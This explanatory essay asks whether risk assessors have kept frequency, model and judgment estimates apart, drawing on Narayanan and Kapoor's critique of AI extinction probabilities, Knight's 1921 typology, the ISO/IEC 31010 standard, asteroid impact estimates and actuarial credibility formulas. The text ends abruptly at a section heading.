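# Whether risk practice ever kept frequency, model and judgment estimates apart

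## What are the three ways of estimating a risk in the 2024 critique of AI extinction probabilities?

Risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Insurers use it to set premiums, engineers to decide how many backup pumps a reactor needs, and governments to choose which dangers to spend money on. The probability can come from a count of past events, a calculation about how a system works, or the opinion of someone who knows the field. These sources are easy to tell apart in principle, but it is harder to say whether professional risk assessors have ever kept them apart in practice. A dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) has made that question politically important.

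Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and forecasters have put probabilities on it that now circulate in policy debates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not rely on these numbers. They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act before seeing the evidence, because a probability carries no authority by itself. They hold that a forecaster has "basically only three known ways" to convince a sceptic, which they call inductive, deductive and subjective estimation. In plainer terms, the first is a frequency estimate (a probability based on how often similar events happened before), the second is a model estimate (a probability calculated from a theory or a description of how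 a system works), and the third is a judgment estimate (a probability that a person states without a full calculation behind it). A single number that depends on at least two of the three is a blended estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that all three ways require the forecaster and the sceptic to share some assumptions that neither can prove.

### Frequencies

The critique's example of a frequency estimate is car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Suppose 600 of a city's 10,000 drivers crashed last year, including 90 of the 1,000 drivers under 25. The estimate for a new driver aged 22 is 6% if the reference class is all drivers and 9% if it is drivers under 25, and the records don't determine which class is right for her.

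Narayanan and Kapoor concede that there is never a clearly correct reference class and that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. They also treat uniqueness as a matter of degree. A coin toss is the least unique event on their scale. Car accidents come next, where estimates might vary by, say, 20% with the choice of dataset, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are more unique, such as Greece's possible exit from the euro, which an analyst could class as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. They place AI extinction well beyond all of these. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

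If intuition picks the reference class, as the critique concedes, a frequency estimate already contains some judgment, and the car insurer differs from the AI forecaster mainly in how much the choice of class matters.

### Models

The 2024 critique takes its example of a model estimate from fiction. In Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, a thief is smashing plaster busts of Napoleon, and before a stakeout Sherlock Holmes puts the odds of catching him at "exactly two to one". The thief is looking for an object hidden in one of six busts from the same batch, and he has broken four. Holmes can rule out the first three because the thief kept searching after breaking them, but the fourth may have held the object. If the object is equally likely to have been in the fourth bust or in either of the two unbroken ones, there is a one in three chance that the search is over and a two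 in three chance that the thief will come for another bust.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the Holmes story that someone with a reliable model can calculate a risk without relying on past observations. But Holmes built his model from the earlier burglaries, including the detail that the thief carried one bust past several houses to break it where there was a lamp. The equal odds are also an assumption. They rest on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability when the evidence favours none over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* has an example where this works well, a prize behind one of three doors, and one where it works badly, a factory that makes cubes up to a foot wide. The chance that a cube is less than half a foot wide is 1/2 if we treat all widths as equally likely, but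 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a theory from which to calculate AI risk. The unknowns concern technological progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than anything in asteroid research, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of AI.

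"Inductive" and "deductive" have their own sense in this argument, and engineers use the same words differently. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), call an analysis inductive if it starts from a faulty part and asks what happens to the whole system. A deductive analysis starts from the failure of the whole and works back to possible causes, a method they nickname "Sherlock Holmesian". Both would count as model estimates for Narayanan and Kapoor. (Holmes himself credits his success to "inductive reasoning".)

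The forward method uses a diagram called an event tree, and the backward method uses one called a fault tree. Probabilistic risk assessment, the standard way of calculating accident probabilities for nuclear plants, combines them. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. Analysts estimate how often the pipe will break. An event tree then maps the plant's possible responses, such as whether the backup cooling starts, and a fault tree shows which combinations of smaller faults would stop it from starting. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup fails one time in 100, the plant loses its cooling this way once in 100,000 years.

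Vesely and colleagues give a smaller example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If either can do the job alone and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But from experience with this type of amplifier, they estimate that 5% of failures are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier disables both. Another 5% are 28 assorted faults whose effects are unclear, which they count as disabling both to be safe. The chance that a single fault disables the system is then 2 in 10,000, two hundred times the first answer. Even this textbook example combines a model (the wiring logic), experience (the 5% shares) and judgment (how to count the 28 unclear faults).

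### Judgment

A forecaster who has neither a reference class nor a theory can only estimate a risk by judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and give AI extinction forecasts as their example. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

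One careful way of using judgment is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. To estimate how often a cooling pipe breaks, an analyst might ask six metallurgists separately for a low, a middle and a high figure, let them read one another's reasons, and average their revised answers. Judgment can also enter as a prior, the probability distribution that someone holds before taking a given set of data into account. For an untried type of valve, an engineer who considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should give the first trial a probability of success of 1/2. After N successes in a row, the probability for the next trial is (N + 1)/(N + 2), a formula of Laplace's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. The probability is therefore 2/3 after one success and 99/100 after 98. The prior strongly affects the early estimates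 but has very little effect after many trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, but that the forecaster does not have to explain it. They therefore do not treat judgment as a third kind of evidence. An expert may be drawing on remembered cases and half-formed theories, but she asks the sceptic to trust her track record.

They then argue that for rare events no track record could earn that trust. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The two differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is under 1%, and there the difference in their scores is tiny. If they answer different questions, luck affects their scores far more than this difference does. Telling F from G with 95% confidence then takes about a hundred million forecasts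 under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the same arithmetic for the logarithmic rule gives something like a hundred thousand, which is still far more than any forecaster's record on comparable questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that any model might be wrong and that no model can supply the probability of its own error, so a forecaster who allows for that possibility has to guess. They direct this argument at people who forecast extinction from AI, but it applies equally to an engineer or an astronomer who makes the same allowance.

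### The asteroid exception

Narayanan and Kapoor accept one estimate of a civilisation-scale danger, the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact, and describe it as a combination of frequency and model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones, which no one has ever seen. They can also use nuclear test data and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact must be to raise enough dust to darken the sky for long enough to ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say the method works only because the system is purely physical.

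Morrison, Chapman and Slovic made such a calculation in *The Impact Hazard* (1993). They estimated the rate of impacts from craters on the dark plains of the moon, which preserve a record of some three billion years of impacts in the Earth's neighbourhood. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a quarter of humanity. A drop of a few degrees over many months would wreck harvests, and few countries store a year's food. Another group's dust calculations suggested that an impact of 100,000 megatons would cause regional crop losses and one of a million megatons would cause global freezing, with a "grey area" in between. Morrison and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at 500,000 megatons, which corresponds to one impact every 500,000 years on the crater curve.

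The rate is the more reliable half of the estimate. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, list eight estimates for asteroids of roughly 140 metres and up, the oldest from 1941. Seven lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year, and the eighth is 1 in 2,000. For their own figure, they simulated the orbits of five million asteroids, drawn from a population model, over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which makes 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. To convert that into a rate for the Earth, they needed the number of real asteroids. Telescopes had found 10,502, and three research groups estimated that this was between about 38% and 55% of the total. Nugent and colleagues took the average, inferred 22,800 asteroids and arrived at about 9 impacts per 100,000 years. One collision more or fewer in the simulation would have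 made it 12 or 6.

For small impacts, where direct counts exist, the counts and the models agree less well. Nesvorný and colleagues, in *NEOMOD 2* (2023), cite satellite records of fireballs that imply a 10-metre object hits about every 10 years, within a factor of two. Their later population model, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), gives one about every 40 years. Tricarico, in *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016), plotted modelled rates beside the fireball record and found that they overlap. According to *NEOMOD 2*, another team chose a slightly steeper extrapolation to bring its rate closer to the fireball record. The disagreement matters little for the global risk, because objects above 100 metres dominate that risk, and Morrison and colleagues found that telescope surveys and lunar craters agree well for them.

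Judgment is used mostly to set the threshold. Morrison and colleagues warned that their threshold could be wrong by at least a factor of ten in either direction, which means a rocky asteroid anywhere from just under 1 to just under 4 kilometres wide. The probability varies greatly across that range. According to the *NEOMOD 3* figures, an asteroid over 1 kilometre wide arrives every 570,000 to 660,000 years, and one over 5 kilometres wide only about every 33 million years.

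The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses asteroids as its example of a risk where data can outweigh an analyst's initial prior. That seems right for the impact rate, but there are no comparable data on how many people would starve after an impact, and more telescopes will not provide them. Nugent and colleagues note that researchers rely on proxies such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. In slides on NASA's model of global effects, Mathias (2019) described the baseline version as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". This matters because a dissent in the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) attributes about half of expected annual asteroid deaths to impacts above the global catastrophe threshold. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*,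 concluded that asteroid risk is less well understood than its reputation suggests, and doubts that a sharp threshold exists.

So the exception is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor make it sound. Its largest uncertainty is not purely physical, because it concerns food stores and social order as well as dust. Morrison and colleagues also thought that an impact at their threshold would probably destabilise civilisation but would not threaten the survival of the species, so their estimate is not one of extinction. The asteroid case still differs from AI. The asteroid guess concerns a quantity that anyone can inspect, with a published range, and it multiplies a rate that independent methods support. AI forecasters have no comparable rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the forecasters' disagreements come down to general differences in worldview.

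### Two readings, and four meanings of "kept apart"

The typology can be read as a claim about how people estimate risks or about which estimates ought to guide policy. The descriptive claim that "most risk estimates are inductive" concerns insurers, engineers and agencies, and the history of those trades could show it to be false. On the normative reading, the typology ranks estimates by how well they deserve to guide policy, and a number without a basis in frequency or a model should not guide it, especially when the policy would restrict people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor keep this normative claim fairly narrow. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity or as an aid to private decisions, they welcome forecasts of AI milestones, and they accept in principle that unique events can have probabilities. They say their case against AI extinction estimates is empirical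 and could in theory change.

If insurers turned out to have always blended their sources, the claim that risk practice keeps the three kinds of estimate apart would be false, but it could still be right that practice should keep them apart. Many numbers that people already trust would then fail that standard, unless its defenders could say which blends are acceptable. One can also share the diagnosis but reject the standard. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe, but thinks that expert opinion may be the best evidence available and proposes other mathematical tools for expressing it.

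A profession could have kept the sources apart in at least four senses, and the answer for the asteroid case is different for each.

- Each number uses one source only. The asteroid estimate plainly fails this test, since crater counts, dust calculations and an adopted threshold all go into one figure.
- Analysts show separate numbers side by side. Tricarico did this for small impacts, with the modelled rate next to the fireball rate.
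- Analysts publish one blended number and label its sources. Morrison and colleagues come close: a reader can tell which part came from craters, which from physics, and where they simply picked a value. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for much the same when they want forecasts to come with a clear account of the process and the evidence.
- Analysts admit one source only when the others fail. Narayanan and Kapoor reason this way when they reach subjective estimates only after reference classes and theories have run out. The asteroid threshold roughly fits the pattern, because the physics narrowed the range to a grey area and judgment picked a point inside it.

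## Who divided risk estimates into three kinds before 2024?

Narayanan and Kapoor's division had at least two forerunners. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities into three types, and in 2009 an international standard on risk assessment listed three approaches to estimating them. Neither matches the 2024 division exactly. Knight's calculated probabilities are those of dice and have little in common with an engineer's model of a reactor. The standard is much closer, but its drafters let readers combine the approaches.

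### Knight's dice, buildings and factories

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, tried to explain why businesses make profits. If everyone could foresee the future, rival firms would bid up the price of labour and materials until no firm earned more than its costs. Profit must therefore come from what firms can't foresee, but unpredictable single events aren't enough to create it. Some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, and nobody knows which will. Suppose a bottle costs $10 to make and 5 in every 100 burst. The maker can recover the whole cost by charging $10.53 for each of the other 95, so the bursting is just another expense. Fire insurance likewise turns losses into a regular expense for people who own too few buildings to have a steady rate of fires.

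This works only if someone knows the proportion, and Knight found two ways of knowing it. One is to calculate it without looking at any results, which gives what he called an a priori probability. If a die is known to be perfect, the chance of a six is one in six, and it would be silly to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. The throws must be identical except for truly random influences. Knight thought that business people almost never meet this type of probability.

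The other way is to count, which gives a statistical probability. Nobody can work out from general principles what share of a city's buildings will burn next year, so an insurer has to make a frequency estimate by tabulating past fires among similar buildings. Knight adds that the insurer must still judge that the old proportion will hold.

Knight called everything else estimates, which he defined as cases where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer does some sums, but no earlier factory extensions are similar enough to show how often such a decision succeeds. The manufacturer still forms an opinion about how the extension will turn out, and a second opinion about how far to trust the first. Knight says that a person's overall confidence can be the product of these two probabilities.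 If the manufacturer gives the extension an 80% chance of paying for itself, and thinks it 75% likely that this figure is sound, the product is 60%. (This is a little too simple, since the extension might pay for itself even if the figure is wrong.) Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same difficulty when they argue that no model can supply the probability of its own error.

### How Knight blurred his own lines

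After drawing these distinctions, Knight spends much of the chapter blurring them. Buildings in the same insurance class are never really alike, and Knight reports that insurers constantly deal with this by defining classes as precisely as they can and by using judgment to adjust the rate for a particular building. Suppose 2 in 1,000 brick warehouses burn each year, and an insurer uses judgment to raise the figure to 3 in 1,000 for a warehouse next to a bakery. The insurer could instead create a separate class for warehouses next to bakeries and calculate a frequency from the fires in it. Knight doubts that there is any ultimate difference between the two procedures. He cites no company records here, so the passage is an economist's observation about the trade and doesn't show how much weight insurers gave to their claims data relative to other information.

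Classes can also be too fine. Knight repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This didn't show that the Philippines were healthier, because the population at home included infants and the old. A fairer comparison would be with people of the same age, sex and occupation. Knight then takes this matching to its limit. If natural laws hold, people who were exactly alike and in exactly the same circumstances would all die at the same moment. The group's death rate in any given year would be either 0 or 100%, and there would be no probability left to estimate. A useful class therefore has to contain people who differ in ways that the actuary can't measure or has decided to ignore.

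Even the a priori probability for a die depends on experience once someone questions it, because the only way to test whether the die is loaded is to throw it many times. Knight himself regarded the propositions of mathematics as ultimately inductions from experience.

Estimates can also become statistics. If similar cases are defined loosely enough, the manufacturer could look up what share of earlier factory extensions succeeded. Knight can hardly imagine anyone relying on that figure in this case, though he allows that the method may have some value in others. He is more interested in grouping all sorts of decisions by the same person and looking at how often that person was right. He thinks an "astounding number" of business decisions depend on a rough sense of somebody's record, and that firms hire and pay people largely for their ability to judge well. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection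 to track records concerns very rare events, so it has much less force against a record of ordinary business decisions.

Knight concluded that the difference between statistical probabilities and estimates is "a matter of degree only". Fire and life insurance lie near one end of the scale and a completely unique judgment lies at the other, with every gradation in between. He thought the extremes never occur in practice, because no insurance class is perfectly uniform and there is probably always something to compare a judgment with.

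A few lines later, however, Knight calls the theoretical difference between the two "of the greatest importance", and by the end of the chapter he insists on a radical distinction between the fallibility of an opinion and a true probability. The two positions are only just compatible, because a scale can be continuous and still have very different ends, as with day and night. His theory of profit depends on the far end of the scale, because a firm can turn a loss into a fixed cost only if it can group similar cases. The theory doesn't require a sharp boundary, and he never says where one would lie.

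In his next chapter, Knight draws the two-part distinction that made him famous. He uses "risk" when the proportions are known, whether from calculation or from statistics, and "uncertainty" when they are not. Dice and fire insurance therefore both count as risk. He also concedes that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group them, and that for a person who faces a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

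Knight ranks the types by exactness, with dice at the top, but not by which should guide action. He thought that nearly all practical decisions rest on opinion, and that the manufacturer would trust his own judgment far more than any statistics on factory extensions. He is describing how people behave, and he doesn't say they are wrong to do it.

### The list in the international standard

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published standard 31010, a general guide to risk assessment techniques for organisations in any industry, in 2009. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011) reproduces the English text as a national standard. The clause on probability describes three approaches as commonly used. An analyst can extrapolate from relevant historical data, use predictive techniques such as fault trees and event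 trees, or obtain expert opinion through a structured process. These correspond closely to frequency, model and judgment estimates. The standard allows analysts to use them "individually or jointly".

The headings overlap, as the instructions under them show. If a chemical company wants to estimate the chance that a storage tank will overflow next year, and the tank hasn't overflowed in 20 years of service, the company needs more than its own record. The drafters warn that an analyst can't treat an event as impossible just because it has never happened, and that any estimate from so few events will be very uncertain. Laplace's formula gives a chance of 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, but it depends on a prior that doesn't come from the record.

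The drafters say that when historical data are unavailable or inadequate, the analyst needs to analyse the system itself. Suppose operators accidentally overfill the tank twice a year, the automatic cut-off fails one time in 100, and the operator misses the alarm one time in 10. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. This is a model estimate, and the drafters tell analysts to take the numbers in it from operating experience or published data. They also require an allowance for a single cause that could disable several parts at once, such as a power cut that stops both the cut-off and the alarm.

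If nobody has counted missed alarms, the company asks specialists for that figure. The drafters recommend formal procedures such as the Delphi method, which elicits expert opinion over several rounds, and tell the experts to use all the relevant information, including historical data, experiments and the design of the system. A specialist who follows this advice will look at alarm records from other plants before answering "one in ten". The resulting estimate of once in 500 years combines counts, a diagram and an opinion based partly on counts.

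The drafters only partly rank the approaches, calling for system analysis where historical data fall short. Elsewhere they say that if full quantification isn't possible or worth the effort, specialists can still usefully rank risks against one another. However, they list expert opinion as an equal among the ways to estimate a probability. Some regulators have written rules that place it below data, but this clause has no such rule.

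The standard is better evidence of what risk professionals considered normal than of what they did. Its drafters meant it to reflect current good practice and excluded ideas that had not yet reached professional consensus. They also said it was not intended for certification, regulation or contracts, so an analyst could ignore it without penalty.

### Before and after 2009

The list may be older than 31010. IEC's *Dependability management* (1995), a guide to analysing the risks of technological systems, covers what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, and it assigns the question of likelihood to "frequency analysis". IEC withdrew the guide in November 2009 and partly replaced it with 31010. Because 31010 reuses several of the guide's sentences and one of its fault trees, it may have taken the three approaches from there too. The 1995 guide expressly excludes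 actuarial matters and insurance, which was Knight's main example.

Standards of that period gave little help in keeping the sources of an estimate apart. Abrahamsson (2000), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*, reviewed eight general standards, including the IEC guide. All of them mentioned uncertainty to some extent, and most told analysts to consider it in their data, models and assumptions, but none explained how. Abrahamsson also quotes Parry (1998), who warned that without a standard way to build the models used in probabilistic risk assessment and describe their uncertainty, the final spread of probabilities will be subjective, because it will depend on the assumptions the analyst chose.

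The second edition of 31010 came out in 2019, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces it. The clause on likelihood no longer lists the three approaches. It now focuses on stating a probability clearly. Its example is a 5% chance that a supplier fails to deliver, which is vague until someone says whether it means 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects, and over what period. The foreword names the main changes since 2009, such as a wider range of techniques, but gives no reason for dropping the list.

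Other passages in the 2019 edition make a clean three-way split harder to defend. The drafters count model output as a kind of data. They note that every step of building a model can involve expert judgment, and they want expert opinion to be informed by evidence and data wherever possible. They also hint at a ranking by listing heavy reliance on expert opinion as one reason a result may be uncertain, but the same list includes unreliable data and models that are too simple for the system.

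The drafters were stricter about labelling. In 2009 they suggested that a report could document its data and assumptions, along with their sources. In 2019 they wrote that analysts should always indicate their sources of information. An analyst can do this by naming the sources of a blended estimate, without calculating a separate estimate from each.

### How close are the three schemes?

| | Knight, 1921 | ISO/IEC list, 2009 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 |
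|---|---|---|---|
| Past events | Statistical probability, from counts within a class of similar cases | Historical data on a relevant type of system or organisation | Inductive estimate, from how often similar events happened |
| Calculation | A priori probability, from equally likely outcomes such as the faces of a die | Predictive techniques such as fault trees and event trees | Deductive estimate, from a theory or a description of how a system works |
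| Judgment | Estimate, where there is no valid class of cases to count | Expert opinion, through a structured process | Subjective estimate, without a full calculation behind it |
| Is mixing allowed? | Yes, and insurers do it constantly | Yes, explicitly | Yes for frequencies and models, as with asteroids; a judgment still needs a basis in one of these |
| Is there a ranking? | By exactness, but not by fitness to guide action | None stated, though system analysis takes over where data are inadequate | Yes, since judgment alone should not guide policy |

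The rows for past events and for judgment agree fairly well. The row for calculation does not, because Knight's a priori class doesn't cover engineering models. A mathematician can calculate the odds for a die just from knowing that its faces are equally likely, but a pump and an alarm have different failure rates, which engineers have to learn from experience before they can put them into a fault tree. Knight would probably have treated the tank calculation as a statistical probability with some reasoning added. He allowed that business hazards admit "a certain small degree of theoretical treatment" as a supplement to experience.

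Sherlock Holmes's odds, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as their example of deduction, fit Knight's scheme no better. Holmes treats three busts as equally likely hiding places, like the faces of a die, but only because he knows of no reason to favour one over another. Knight thought that we know more than this about a fair coin, because we know positively that there is no reason for it to favour heads. Holmes is more like a person in another of Knight's examples, who knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each, and so would have to bet as if the chances were even. Knight thought this a poor account of what probability means, and he contrasted it with the position of someone who knows that there are three red balls for every black one.

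There is no sign that Narayanan and Kapoor took their division from Knight or from the standards, so it is safer to say only that the divisions are similar. Anyone who asks where a probability could come from is likely to think of records, calculations and opinions. The similarity still matters for the descriptive reading of the 2024 typology, because risk professionals did recognise three such approaches, and 31010 called them common. The earlier texts do not support the further idea that practitioners used them separately.

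The ranking is the larger departure. Under the 2009 list, an organisation may rely on expert opinion alone if it obtains the opinion systematically and the experts consult the available evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would not let a government do so when deciding on policies that restrict people's freedom. The two positions don't directly conflict, because 31010 is voluntary guidance for organisations and excludes regulatory use. They come closest in the 2019 edition, where the drafters write that conventional techniques may not be useful or meaningful for very novel issues on which there is little experience. An organisation might then combine several techniques to reach a partial understanding, and would have to make its judgments in light of its own values, society's values and the views of the people affected. The drafters don't say that it needs a probability to do this.

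## Do insurers price ordinary risks from claims records alone?

Car insurance is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a frequency estimate, but Knight's remarks on fire insurers suggest that judgment also enters insurance prices. Papers that American actuaries wrote for one another describe pricing in much more detail. They deal with casualty insurance, which covers accidents and liability, and the earliest concern a kind of policy with hardly any claims to count.

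### Rates before records

Between 1911 and 1920, American states began requiring employers to insure their workers against job-related injury and illness, according to Goldman in *Bayes' Gift*. Workers' compensation insurance had existed in Europe for some time, but Hewitt, in *Credibility*, reports that there was almost no data on American conditions apart from claims under the employers' liability policies that the new insurance replaced. In November 1914, actuaries founded the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Society of America, partly to work out what to charge for the new insurance. The first two papers in its *Proceedings* (1914) are about compensation rates.

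Insurers needed prices before they could build up claims records. *Determination of Pure Premiums* reports that New York's rate-makers announced they would multiply the claims costs recorded in Massachusetts by a fixed factor, to allow for insurers' expenses and the difference between the two states' laws. Rates made this way were based on claims records, but somebody had to judge that Massachusetts workers were a suitable reference class for New York.

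In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary*, one of the two opening papers, Mowbray calculated how many records an insurer needs to estimate the pure premium, the part of the price that covers expected claims. He called a pure premium dependable if it was very likely to be close to its true value, and in his examples he required a 90% chance of being within 10%. He assumed that 5.52% of workers suffer a temporary disability each year, and found that an insurer would need a year's records on 4,605 workers to estimate that rate. Deaths were much rarer, at 0.06% a year, so estimating their rate would require records on 448,264 workers. In both cases the insurer needs roughly 250 to 270 claims.

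Mowbray then relaxed the requirement for deaths, because they made up only about a sixth of the total cost and an error in their rate mattered less. He calculated that 12,452 workers would keep that error within the relaxed limit, though he thought the whole premium would need considerably more. He also pointed out that the calculation is circular, because it requires the accident probability that the insurer is trying to find. His own figures came from a hypothetical table that another actuary, Albert Whitney, had drawn up for California. The 90% and the 10% were also choices, and halving the permitted error to 5% would quadruple the number of workers needed.

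Even a dependable premium holds only while conditions stay the same. Mowbray gave the example of workers who gradually become more willing to claim. He also excluded catastrophes, which made his test unsuitable for coal mining. For the same reason, insurers have since had to find other methods for hurricanes and terrorism.

### Weighing an employer's record against its class

Mowbray's test separates records that are large enough from those that aren't, but most employers' records are too small to rely on and still contain useful information. Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) describes how a committee of actuaries dealt with this. In his example, an insurer that knows nothing else about a machine shop should charge it the average rate for machine shops. But the shop also has its own accident record, which usually implies a different rate and may be a better guide if the shop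 is large.

The committee's answer was to take a weighted average. In the form that Hewitt gives, it is

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × other information, where Z = n/(n + K).

Z is the credibility weight, which runs from 0 to 1, n is the amount of experience, and K is a positive number that sets how quickly Z grows with n. Suppose a haulage company has made 20 claims in 1,000 truck-years (a truck-year is one truck on the road for one year). Its own rate is 0.020 claims per truck-year, and the rate for its class is 0.010. If K is 3,000, Z is 1,000/(1,000 + 3,000), or 0.25. The estimated rate is then 0.25 × 0.020 + 0.75 × 0.010, or 0.0125 claims per truck-year.

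An actuary who sets K at 3,000 is in effect adding 3,000 imaginary truck-years to the company's record, with claims at the class rate. The combined record has 30 imaginary claims and 20 real ones in 4,000 truck-years, which again gives 0.0125 claims per truck-year.

The actuary has to decide which class the company belongs to, what K should be, and whether next year's roads will be more or less dangerous than when the claims happened. Each decision can involve judgment. The table changes one of these choices at a time and keeps the company's claims record the same.

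| Choice | Z | Estimated claims per truck-year |
|---|---|---|
| As above: class rate 0.010, K = 3,000, no trend | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| K = 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.0150 |
| K = 9,000 | 0.10 | 0.0110 |
| A more dangerous class, with a rate of 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.0155 |
| Claims expected to rise by 10% | 0.25 | 0.0138 |

The same 20 claims can support estimates from 0.0110 to 0.0155, the highest about 40% above the lowest. None of the choices behind these estimates is obviously absurd.

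Whitney explained that a firm's own record should count for more when the firms in its class differ widely, because an unusual record is then more likely to reflect a real difference in risk. Among nearly identical firms, it is probably just luck, and the class rate should count for more. But he thought measuring the spread within every class was impossible in practice, so he assumed that firms' true risks follow a bell curve around the class average. W. W. Greene, who chaired the committee, suggested assuming that all the firms in a class carry the same risk and comparing only how much data lay behind each rate. Both assumptions lead to a formula of the same form, but with different weights.

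Class rates often included judgment too. Whitney says that in most classes the rate rested on too little experience, and that in many cases rate-makers had "supplemented" it by judgment. An employer's premium could therefore include judgment twice, in the class rate and in the weight.

### Bailey's complaint and Mayerson's restatement

Hewitt, himself a casualty actuary, says that for decades his predecessors "copped out" of calculating K and picked whatever value was convenient. He says they also gave in to large customers with good safety records, who wanted insurers to price them on those records alone. Under the formula, Z approaches 1 but never reaches it, so actuaries added a rule that gave a record full credibility (Z = 1) above a certain number of claims. If Hewitt is right, some of the prices closest to pure frequency estimates came about partly because these customers had bargaining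 power.

Academic statisticians had the opposite complaint, that actuaries relied on too much besides the data. Arthur Bailey, an actuary who came to insurance from statistical research, spent his first year or so proving to himself that the profession's procedures were mathematically unsound. By 1950 he had changed his mind and complained, in a passage Mayerson quotes in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, that nearly all textbook statistical methods assumed prior knowledge to be "worthless". He thought only actuaries had organised a revolt against this assumption.

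In another text from 1950, reprinted in *Discussions of Papers Published in Volume XLIX*, Bailey described how insurers price a new kind of cover. The underwriters, who decide what risks to accept, may disagree widely about the rate, but they always settle on one and soon come to think of it as the right rate. When claims arrive, they ask how much to change the rate rather than what it should have been. On this account, the price of a new cover starts as a judgment estimate and becomes more of a frequency estimate as claims come in. Bailey was defending his profession's habits in general terms, so his account doesn't show how long the original opinion kept affecting the rate in any particular line of business.

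He also showed that the credibility formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, under certain assumptions about how claims arise. In Mayerson's 1964 version, the current rate is the centre of a prior, and the actuary must also say how wide the prior is. Suppose the current rate is 0.10 claims per insured per year. Mayerson calculates that this rate deserves as much weight as about 3,600 insured-years of data if the actuary's uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 0.005, but only about 220 if the standard deviation is 0.02.

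An actuary's confidence in the current rate makes a large difference to the price. If 1,000 new insured-years produce a claim rate of 0.12, the more confident actuary gives the new data a weight of 0.22 and raises the rate to 0.104. The less confident one gives them a weight of 0.82 and raises it to 0.116. Mayerson remarked that actuaries had never asked themselves how confident they were in the current rate. They had still been answering that question whenever they chose K, which expresses that confidence. He added that if an actuary or an insurance commissioner starts with a narrow enough prior, no amount of data will make them give it up entirely.

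However, K can be estimated rather than guessed. Hewitt credits the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann with showing in general that K equals the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to real differences between the insured. For the trucks, the chance variance is about 0.010 per truck-year, so setting K at 3,000 implies that the true rates of different companies have a standard deviation of about 0.0018. An insurer with records on hundreds of haulage companies can estimate that standard deviation. If it turned out to be 0.0032, K should be about 1,000, and the estimate for our company would rise to 0.015.

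Bühlmann's result weakens the case for treating every credibility estimate as mostly judgment. When K and the class rate both come from records, the formula mainly combines two frequencies. The insurer still uses judgment to group these companies together and to make any adjustment for trend. But Hewitt also reported that practice lagged far behind the theory.

### Longley-Cook and the colliding airliners

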